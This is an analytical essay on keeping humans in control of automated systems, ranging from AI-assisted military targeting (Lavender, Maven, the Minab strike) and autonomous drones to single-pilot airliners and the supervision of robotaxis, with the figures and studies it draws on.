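The best-known allegation of hasty approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army used its lists despite knowing that about 10 percent of the names were wrong. Officers reportedly spent around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

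The Israeli military rejected this account. It acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its systems help human analysts and do not replace them. It described the figures as "baseless in fact", according to The Cove. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the most important human decision was the choice of that level, which commanders made before any reviewer saw a name.

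Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the public record. But the time spent on each target greatly affects how much work it takes to review a list of 1,000 proposals.

| Time per proposal | Total reviewing time | Reviewers needed to finish in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5 hours 33 minutes | 1 |
| 200 seconds | 55 hours 33 minutes | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 50 |

If 10 percent of 1,000 proposals are wrong, the list contains 100 mistakes. A reviewer who catches half of them and rejects no correct proposals approves 950 targets, of which 50, or about one in 19, are wrong. A second reviewer who also catches half would cut the 50 to 25, unless the two share a mistaken reading, as the people watching the car in Kabul did.

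Software that lowers the error rate can still increase the number of mistakes. Suppose a staff working by hand approves 100 targets a week and gets 10 wrong. With software, the same staff might approve 1,000 a week and get 50 wrong. The error rate has halved, from 10 percent to 5 percent, but there are five times as many mistakes. A military that adopts such software to find more targets therefore needs better checking to keep the number of mistakes from rising.

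Increases of this size are realistic. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, an American unit using the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps to identify targets, needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In October the Pentagon still had not released its investigation and planned to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. What the public knows about the software's role comes from Bloomberg News, which interviewed unnamed officials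 familiar with the inquiry.

In their account, the error began with old data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. Satellite images showed that walls had separated it from the base by around 2017. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a different system.

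Before the war, staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had taken hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that some of them expected it to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

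If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, in which staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the data were sound. The published accounts do not show that Maven chose the school by itself, or that a slower process without it would have found the mistake. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding does not establish what the software did.

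Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. This seems a better use of software than proposing more targets, because it gives the reviewer grounds to reject one. After the Kabul strike, the Air Force's inspector general wanted a person to do much the same job.

Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, was a platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009 when he authorised his men to fire on what radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated was the enemy. They fired on the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos says he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have prevented this, but he wants a person to keep the final decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not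 in close combat among civilians.

However, a checking tool can itself cause errors of omission. If it catches most outdated records, staff may stop looking for the rest. Before Minab, some staff already thought that Maven was checking for outdated records.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Two months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document in an article that NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future envisages AI-initiated actions that would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

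The doctrine also warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It states that automation does not replace human thinking, and it leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. But it does not provide the ethical guidelines that it says such systems require.

The Pentagon's assurance that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" covers only current practice, and it sets no minimum for the time or evidence an officer must have. An officer who accepts a computer's proposal after 20 seconds would satisfy it. The assurance also doesn't make clear whether "critical operational decisions" include setting the threshold that determines which targets the officer sees.

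### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is an attempt to set such a minimum. Its supporters define it in different ways, but they usually want the person responsible for an attack to:

- know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful
- understand what the system can do and where it is likely to fail
- have the time and authority to refuse
- answer for the decision afterwards.

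A reviewer who has 20 seconds and a score to judge a target would fail this test despite being in the loop, while a commander who sends a radar-hunting drone over an empty valley might pass, depending on whose definition is used.

The standard is still vague, since "enough" knowledge is no easier to measure than the "appropriate" judgement in US policy. But the conditions can be turned into procedures. The Cove suggests a short script for the legal adviser, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. It also suggests a second approver for riskier strikes, and a warning label on proposals from recently updated models or from data of unknown origin. Each of these would take some time, but an officer could use them without waiting for governments to agree on a definition.

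Governments have not agreed on a standard for human control. In September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", though related defence guidance also uses "meaningful human control". The Cove points out that the same law of war underlies all these phrases. They differ mainly in the procedures, training and record-keeping they imply.

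### The argument over a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people or whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions it has proposed since 2021 include limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack, and a requirement that people can supervise the weapon and step in.

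States that oppose new binding rules, including the United States and Russia, have argued that the existing law of war is enough because it already forbids commanders to target civilians or cause them excessive harm with any weapon. They also say that a treaty would be premature while states disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and that it could ban systems that turn out to be more accurate than people. They worry about cheating too, because an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for human approval. The United States has instead promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024.

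Cheating is a real problem, and a treaty would have to rely partly on records and tests that militaries are reluctant to share. The argument from existing law is weaker, because the law forbids an attack on a school but does not specify how much time a reviewer must have or how recent the satellite image must be. States also sometimes ban weapons early. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before such weapons were widely used.

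They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which is also the forum for the talks on autonomous weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a few can block what most want. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on a binding instrument. The convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, did not agree to those negotiations. It gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, according to Anews.

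The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Even a binding treaty might not cover software like Lavender or Maven. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, whereas the users of this software say it proposes targets for a person to approve. Unless the drafters address that approval directly, the new rules might not apply to a 20-second review.

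## What the human costs in delay, radio links and staff

Keeping a human in the loop requires staff, and it can also add delay and require a radio link that an enemy can break. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each proposed target may be doing so because there are too few officers for the number of targets. The size of each burden depends on the person's job.

### Flying by satellite

A crew in Nevada can fly a Reaper over Asia through a satellite about 36,000 km above the equator. The video travels at least 72,000 km up and down, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light, and the pilot's command takes as long to go back. Distance therefore adds about half a second, and processing the video and passing it between ground stations adds more. SatNews (2009) puts the delay at two seconds. An older report, *A Division of Labor* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives six seconds for the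 Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor.

Delay is most dangerous when a person is working the innermost control loop. Suppose a gust tips a wing just before landing. The pilot corrects, sees no change on the screen for 2 seconds because of the delay, and corrects again. Both corrections then take effect, the aircraft rolls too far the other way, and the pilot keeps reacting too late. At 50 metres per second, the aircraft also covers 100 metres of runway before the pilot sees the result of any correction.

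The US Air Force dealt with the delay by stationing a second crew near the runway. According to Air Combat Command, these crews handled takeoff and landing over a direct radio link, and a crew in the United States flew the rest of the mission. In the older Predator report, the handover came about 25 miles (40 km) out, and a squadron commander said the delay was the only reason the US-based crews didn't fly the whole flight.

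A 2-second delay hardly matters to a crew that only sets a new heading, because the onboard autopilot keeps the wings level. The newer solution is therefore to automate take-off and landing as well. In *SLR*, Munguia describes how Reaper crews can now start, taxi, take off and land the aircraft from a distant base, which reduces the need to put aircrew in dangerous places. Some people still have to be at the airfield. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite in ACE* describes an exercise in North Dakota in which technicians learned to do the inspections and engine runs that a larger team would normally handle.

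Satellites in low orbits could shorten the delay. At an altitude of 1,000 km, the distance adds only about a hundredth of a second to the round trip. In *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World*, General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, reports a significant reduction in early tests. But automation has already removed much of the problem the delay causes, while leaving the crew in control of the aircraft.

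### When there is no time to ask

Most of the delay in a ship's response to an incoming missile comes from its crew, so faster satellite links can't help. A missile flying just above the waves may stay below the radar's horizon until it is about 28 km away. At 900 metres per second, it arrives 31 seconds later. If the ship needs 8 seconds to track and identify the missile, and must fire at least 5 seconds before impact, the officer in charge has 18 seconds to decide whether to fire.

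That is enough time to approve one interception. If each approval takes 6 seconds, the officer can approve three, and a fourth missile gets through. Against missiles flying at 300 metres per second, the same officer would have 80 seconds and could approve 13. Requiring human approval therefore lets many more missiles through when they are faster or more numerous.

The crew can avoid most of this delay by authorizing the system in advance to fire by itself, for a limited time and in a limited direction, and then watching for mistakes. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed the risk of doing this when friendly aircraft are nearby.

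### Jamming

Most drones that wait for a person's commands need a radio link, which an enemy can jam by broadcasting a stronger signal on the same frequencies. Large drones are vulnerable because they depend on satellites. An article from Air Combat Command criticizes the Air Force for relying on commercial satellites for almost 20 years while it faced enemies who could do little to interfere with them.

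In the war in Ukraine, both sides use huge numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from the nose camera. Russia uses two kinds of jamming, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Large transmitters disrupt wide areas, and portable ones protect a valuable vehicle or position within about 200 to 300 metres.

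The small jammers work because they cut the radio link during the drone's final approach. A drone flying at 25 metres per second crosses the last 300 metres in 12 seconds. A pilot who loses the picture for those 12 seconds cannot follow a moving truck or correct for wind. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, especially as the drone descends towards its target. Ukrainian jamming sometimes cuts the links to Ukraine's own drones as well.

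### Letting the drone finish the attack

Terminal guidance, which Ukrainians often call last-mile navigation, gives the end of the flight to the drone. CSIS describes how one widely used system, the VGI-9, works:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the target area. If jamming breaks the link on the way, a cruise mode holds its height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
2. The pilot finds a target on the video and locks on to it.
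3. The drone tracks the target with its camera and steers itself into it. If the link still works, the pilot can make small adjustments.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its drone module costs about $50 to $100. Software on the module tracks the target while a separate program flies the drone.

According to CSIS, automatic target recognition can lock on from an average of 1 km in combat. At 25 metres per second, the drone then takes 40 seconds to reach the target. If a jammer covers the last 300 metres, the pilot may still be able to intervene for the first 28 seconds but not for the final 12. The pilot is in the loop when choosing the target, on the loop until the drone reaches the jammed area, and out of the loop after that.

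Under US policy, this drone would normally count as a semi-autonomous weapon, like a fire-and-forget missile. If a civilian steps into the road in the last 12 seconds, the pilot can't stop the drone, whereas a crew guiding a Hellfire missile by laser might still be able to steer it away.

Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone can fly parts of its route by itself, through a belt of jamming about 60 km wide along the border. CSIS reports that its final approach is still mainly manual, unlike that of some other drones built to get through jamming, even when the target is more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials would not explain how the operators keep in contact with the drone.

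### How much terminal guidance improves the odds

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. It also says a unit can often use one or two drones per target rather than eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a unit needs about eight drones per hit on average at a 12 percent hit rate and 1.3 at a 75 percent rate.

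The evidence for these figures is weak. They come from interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with companies, some of which sell the guidance systems. Several interviewees agreed on the numbers, but nobody appears to have given the same pilots the same kinds of targets and compared their results with the guidance on and off. Units may also save the more expensive guided drones for clearer targets or better weather, which would make the guidance look more effective than it is.

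The gain from guidance also depends on the baseline. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, uses that range as the baseline and gives about 80 percent with AI. On those figures, guidance multiplies the hit rate by 1.6 to 2.7, compared with 3.5 to 8 on CSIS's main figures. "Hit" is also a loose term, because current systems can usually reach a tank but can't reliably strike its weakest point.

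Autonomous guidance probably still helps, because even a skilled pilot can't steer by video once the picture is lost. It also reduces training time, since soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS. The gain may therefore be largest for an army that is short of experienced pilots.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of its drone purchases. Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that she thought the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, but her estimate doesn't show how many were delivered.

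### Keeping the human on a wire

Some drones keep the pilot in control by replacing the radio with an optical fibre. The fibre unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies, carrying video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Radio jammers cannot affect the signal, hills don't block it, and the drone sends out no radio waves that would reveal its position. The pilot can keep watching until impact and steer the drone away if the target proves to be wrong.

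The fibre limits the drone's range and mobility. A drone with 15 km of fibre can't go further than 15 km, and every detour uses some of that length. The fibre can snag on a tree or break, so the pilot has to avoid tight turns and flying back over the same ground. The spool also takes up part of the weight the drone can carry. If a drone can lift 3 kg and the spool weighs 1.5 kg, only half is left for explosives or a bigger battery. A longer fibre extends the range but weighs more.

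An army can beat jamming without letting the drone decide more for itself by controlling it through a fibre-optic cable. This suits a careful attack on a position a few kilometres away, where a clear picture is worth the cable's weight, but it is useless against a refinery 1,000 km away.

### A drone that may choose for itself

The Russian V2U may go further than terminal guidance. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described it as an attack drone that can use AI to search for and select targets by itself. If that is right and nobody approves the target during the flight, the V2U would be an autonomous weapon by the US definition.

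The claim deserves some caution because it comes from one side in the war, and a captured drone is better evidence of what equipment it carried than of how its crew used it. A camera and a powerful computer could allow the drone to attack fully independently, or to find targets for an operator to confirm whenever there is a radio link. The V2U may also have operated differently on different flights.

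The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, wrote that month that the two sides were adding limited AI to new drones as a step toward fully AI-powered ones. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard similarly described the existing technology as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance.

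| Design | Who picks the target | What happens if a jammer cuts the radio | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio control | Pilot, on video | The attack usually fails | Many lost drones |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot, before lock-on | The drone finishes the attack | Nobody can call it off |
| Optical fibre | Pilot, on video | Nothing, since it doesn't use radio | Range, weight and mobility |
| V2U, if the Ukrainian account is right | The drone | The drone can keep searching | No human judgement of the individual target |

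### The crew of an uncrewed aircraft

A remotely piloted aircraft still needs a paid pilot. Air Force Reserve Command lists three people in the control station for a Predator or Reaper flight: a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator. Filling those three seats around the clock takes 504 hours of work a week, or about 13 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave, illness or training. In 2009, SatNews reported that the Air Force wanted to go from 34 drones in the air at once to 50, which would have needed about 630 people for those seats alone.

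Keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, according to Air Force figures from around 2011. Most of them maintained the aircraft or worked on the intelligence it collected, and some operated it near the runway.

An aircraft that flew itself perfectly would reduce staffing by less than it might seem. It would still need maintenance, and somebody would still have to work out whether the man on the video is a bomber or an aid worker. Software can also do some of the work of watching the video, but then the military has to decide how far to trust it.

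### How many machines one person can manage

The usual way to cut the number of operators is to give each one more machines. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed a simple equation for how many robots one person can handle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting for attention:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

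FO is fan-out. NT is neglect time, how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops too far. IT is interaction time, how long a person needs to restore that performance. WT is wait time, how long the machine waits for the person.

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of an operator's attention. While it flies alone, the operator can spend a minute on each of 10 others, so one operator can manage 11 drones. If each drone also waits a minute for the operator, the number falls to 6.

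| Time alone | Attention needed | Wait | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 1 min | 0 | 11 |
| 10 min | 1 min | 1 min | 6 |
| 10 min | 1 min | 4 min | 3 |
| 20 min | 1 min | 1 min | 11 |

Engineers can raise fan-out by making the machine more independent. In the last row, doubling the time alone makes up for the one-minute wait.

Even without waits, 11 drones is too optimistic, because the operator would be busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance dropped significantly when people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Keeping to that limit would reduce the number of drones to 7. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list other doubtful assumptions behind the original equation, including that machines need help one at a time and that the operator always turns to the right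 one.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. One group had only a table of times and targets, and another saw the same information as a timeline. A third also got recommendations from the computer. For a fourth group, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

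Once people turned to a drone in trouble, they took 82 seconds on average to deal with it. Drones in a queue waited 35 seconds, but those with problems the operator hadn't noticed waited an average of 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, with the smallest drop in the group with automatic firing.

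The group that received recommendations, which were meant to reduce their work, struggled most. The computer highlighted busy periods later in the mission, and people became so absorbed in rearranging the schedule that they lost track of what the drones were doing at the time.

With only three people in each group, the percentages are rough, and the equation is meant as an upper limit rather than a forecast. The finding about unnoticed problems fits the experiments on complacency, though. It also means that making drones more independent has a drawback, because the longer each drone can work alone, the more drones a commander will assign to one person, and the less that person will know about each one.

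### Swarms and the planned US command

The limit on fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, explains much of the pressure for swarms, in which drones coordinate with each other and a person directs the group. Suppose one officer supervises 20 armed drones that all find a target at once. If each approval takes a minute, the last drone waits 19 minutes for its review to start, and by then its target may have gone or its battery may have run out. More careful reviews would make the wait much longer.

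The military could add officers, accept the lost targets, or let one decision cover several drones. Ordering 20 drones to attack a particular column of tanks takes about as long as ordering one. That saves much staff time, but if the tanks scatter, software has to decide which vehicles the order covers. When CSIS published its study in 2025, Ukraine had tried swarms only on a small scale and had not fielded a true swarm.

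The US military's plans for large numbers of drones will make the staffing problem more pressing. When Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, he argued that Ukraine had shown the need for a system that adapts quickly, rather than any one type of drone. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*, reports that Hegseth wants to combine buying and operating drones, and to link soldiers directly with engineers and companies.

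The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander for its Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and have an initial capability by 1 October, according to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It needs Congress to create the command and wants to discuss the new powers with lawmakers by the end of December. The memo says that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

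The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost more than the drones used against them. Operators are part of that cost, so a crew of three makes sense for an aircraft worth tens of millions of dollars but not for a drone worth a few hundred. Even so, the plan calls for new military careers in robotics. The memo's milestones don't set how many drones one person may control or how much time that person must have to approve an attack.

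### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft makers have proposed a smaller saving in crew for airliners. Large airliners need at least two pilots at the controls, and long flights carry extra pilots so that some can rest. Under the proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would stay at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps, and both would be there for take-off and landing.

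The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German researchers to find out whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is the researchers' opinion, not a ruling, but EASA has taken the same view. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead.

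Part of the problem is the time a sleeping pilot needs before taking over. People think poorly for a while after waking, an effect called sleep inertia, which earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes. An airliner cruising at 900 km/h covers 525 km in that time. In the simulator trials, the woken pilot was not supposed to act or help with decisions for the first 15 minutes. Most crews found this hard to follow in an emergency, especially if the woken pilot was the captain.

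The pilot left alone also has nobody to check decisions. In one simulator session, the pilot chose an unsuitable airport to divert to and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the options together. If the pilot falls ill, no one else is in the cockpit to notice. In a simulation the researchers cite, a colleague took about 90 seconds on average to do so. A colleague can pick up signs such as sweating or odd inputs, and the researchers found no sensor system that was as good. Toilet breaks are also a problem, since healthy pilots average a little over two hours between visits and the trial shifts lasted two and a half.

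The researchers did not show that flying with one pilot during cruise would be unsafe. Aircraft makers had not given them details of some of the systems meant to help, and one small experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on how crews performed. But those who want to remove the second pilot have to show that it is safe, and they have not done so.

The savings from having only one pilot in the cockpit during the cruise also look smaller than expected. Rutten and colleagues found that most of an airline's costs would stay the same, while the systems, procedures and training needed to replace the second pilot would add new ones. They saw a possible benefit if regulators let two pilots work longer flights, but found no sign that this would happen.

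### Remote assistants and supervising drivers

Robotaxi companies have removed the driver from the car and use a smaller number of remote staff to assist it. When a car can't find a way past a blocked lane, for example, a remote assistant looks through its cameras and suggests a route or responds to a query from its software, while the car does the driving. This arrangement suits a slow link and lets each assistant cover many cars, because a car, unlike an airliner, can stop and wait.

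Cruise, General Motors' now-closed robotaxi service, said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time and that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At 3 percent, one perfectly efficient assistant could in theory cover 33 cars, but Cruise needed spare capacity because several cars could need help at once. Assistants were also only part of the staff. The New York Times reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers for each car, more than the one driver at a time that each car replaced.

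Waymo's ratio is higher. Early in 2026 it told a US senator that it had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Not all of those cars would have been driving at once, and the figure leaves out the people who clean, charge and recover them. Such a ratio works only if the cars' problems are independent. A power cut that stops every traffic light in a city could leave hundreds of cars needing help at once, and most would have to wait in the road.

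A private car with partial automation has a fan-out of one. If the driver can safely look away for only a couple of seconds at a time, they can't do other useful work, let alone supervise a second car. Someone who commutes by car for an hour a day, 230 days a year, watches the road for 230 hours a year whether or not the car is steering. Partial automation may make those hours less tiring, but it doesn't free them up. A Level 3 car frees up some of them, though so far mostly in traffic jams.

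Based on Waymo's figures, an hour of driving would take about 1.4 minutes of a remote assistant's shift if the whole fleet were on the road, or 2.8 minutes if half of it were. By comparison, a Level 2 driver supervises the car for the full hour.

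## Whether human control and autonomy must be traded

Automation is how much of the work a machine does, and autonomy is how much it can do when no person is available. Over an hour's drive, a Level 2 driver supervises the whole time, while a remote assistant may help for only a minute or two. That difference doesn't by itself show that keeping human control means giving up autonomy.

By definition, a machine that must wait for approval can't act when nobody is there to give it. This can be a serious problem, for example when a drone's signal is jammed. But Shneiderman thinks that automating more of a job doesn't always leave the person with less control over the result.

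### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Shneiderman replaces Sheridan and Verplank's single scale with a chart that has two axes, one for human control and one for automation. He uses it to compare four designs for a hospital pump that gives patients pain medicine.

| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Little human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine chooses the dose from the time of day and body sensors |
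| **Much human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock blocks another for 6 to 10 minutes | The patient squeezes the trigger, and software picks a dose to suit the patient and the disease |

The pump design at the bottom right scores high on both human control and autonomy because the patient and the software decide different things. Only the patient knows how much it hurts, while the software may be better at working out a safe dose. The pump still depends on the patient, who gets no more medicine while asleep. This dependence makes the pump safer, because a very drowsy patient may already have had too much.

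A warship's missile defence fits the chart less well, because the officer and the machine would both be deciding whether to fire in the same few seconds. If the officer has 18 seconds, a better display that cut each approval from 6 seconds to 4 would allow four interceptions instead of three, but every approval would still take time the ship needs. Shneiderman accepts that some devices leave no time for a person, so his objection shows that control and autonomy don't always have to be traded, but they still do in cases like this one.

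His framework also lacks a way to measure human control, as he admits. Without one, a maker can claim that almost any product scores high on both axes. In 2020 he judged that self-driving cars had plenty of automation but too little human control, and hoped that cars would have both by 2040. Waymo's robotaxis have since built a good safety record while giving their passengers very little control, which suggests that a car may not need both to be safe.

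### What supervision adds to a car

The ideal test would compare the same self-driving car on the same roads with and without an attentive supervisor. The available studies make other comparisons, so their results need careful interpretation.

In 2021 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, found no clear evidence in insurance claims that cars with partial automation crash less than similar cars without it, as they should if supervised automation combined the strengths of driver and machine. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further reduction. For BMWs and Minis, the reduction was 13 percent with warning and emergency braking, and 25 percent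 for cars that also had adaptive cruise control. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction that HLDI could distinguish from chance.

Insurance claims don't record the type of road or whether the system was on. Most drivers use partial automation only occasionally, so a real benefit on motorways could be hard to detect among thousands of low-speed bumps. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked at police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, and counted only the kinds that partial automation might prevent.

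| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Front-to-rear crashes, compared with no crash avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

Other differences in the cars or their buyers probably explain much of the apparent benefit of partial automation in the last row. The benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT's lane centring works only behind another vehicle. The difference was also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good headlights. In the BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect of partial automation on lane-departure crashes.

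The clearest benefit in these results came from automatic emergency braking, which roughly halved rear-end crashes in the cars studied. It leaves the driver in charge nearly all the time, with nothing to supervise, and takes over only when a crash is close, much as the F-16's automatic pull-up does. The results don't show that partial automation makes cars more dangerous, and newer systems may be better than the ones in these cars, which were five to eleven years old when IIHS published.

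Tesla's figures for its newer supervised system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), are much more favourable. According to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, the company counted 1,579 serious collisions (those that set off an airbag or another restraint) in 9.48 billion miles with FSD on, or one every 6.0 million miles. Tesla estimates that the average US car has one every 660,000 miles, which makes FSD look nine times safer. Senator Markey's office objects that the average car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many of its safety features.

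Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas avoids that objection. Teslas driven manually with active safety features on had one serious collision every 2.0 million miles. FSD may explain part of the remaining threefold difference, but drivers choose when to switch it on. If they use it on clear, familiar roads and drive themselves through snow or roadworks, FSD will look safer even if it has no effect. Under Tesla's five-second rule, some collisions after failed takeovers also count as manual driving.

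### Waymo's cars without a driver

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study that has not yet been peer reviewed, is the most careful independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. It covers July 2021 to December 2024. The comparison was difficult mainly because robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report even a crash that injures someone.

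The researchers cut 1,692 company reports to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or happened under manual driving. They read the remaining descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, which they compared with about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles of human driving.

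| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. If chance were the only source of error, the true reduction would probably be between 60 and 75 percent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, and Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often, though that figure is based on only two crashes. The Austin result means very little because there were only two crashes there.

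Several other differences could affect the comparison:

- **Roads.** The researchers excluded motorways for both groups, but nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8 percent for human drivers. They had no mileage by speed limit, so they couldn't correct for this.
- **Area.** In the San Francisco region, Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, while the human figures also covered Oakland and other places nearby.
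- **Weather and light.** Wet roads accounted for a similar, small share of crashes in both groups, and darkness for a larger share of Waymo's. Again there was no mileage to turn these shares into rates.
- **Passengers.** In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo, so there were fewer people to injure.
- **The human drivers.** They include people who were drunk, distracted or in old cars. A sober driver in a new car is a harder standard to beat.
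- **Remote help.** Waymo's cars can ask staff for advice, so the record belongs to the cars and the staff together.

These factors seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, which is more than three to one. In its own later analysis, Waymo (2026) reports similar results over a longer distance, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries in more than 220 million miles to March 2026. IIHS's president, David Harkey, still credits the cars with safety only "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Other companies' cars, or Waymo's in new cities, could do worse.

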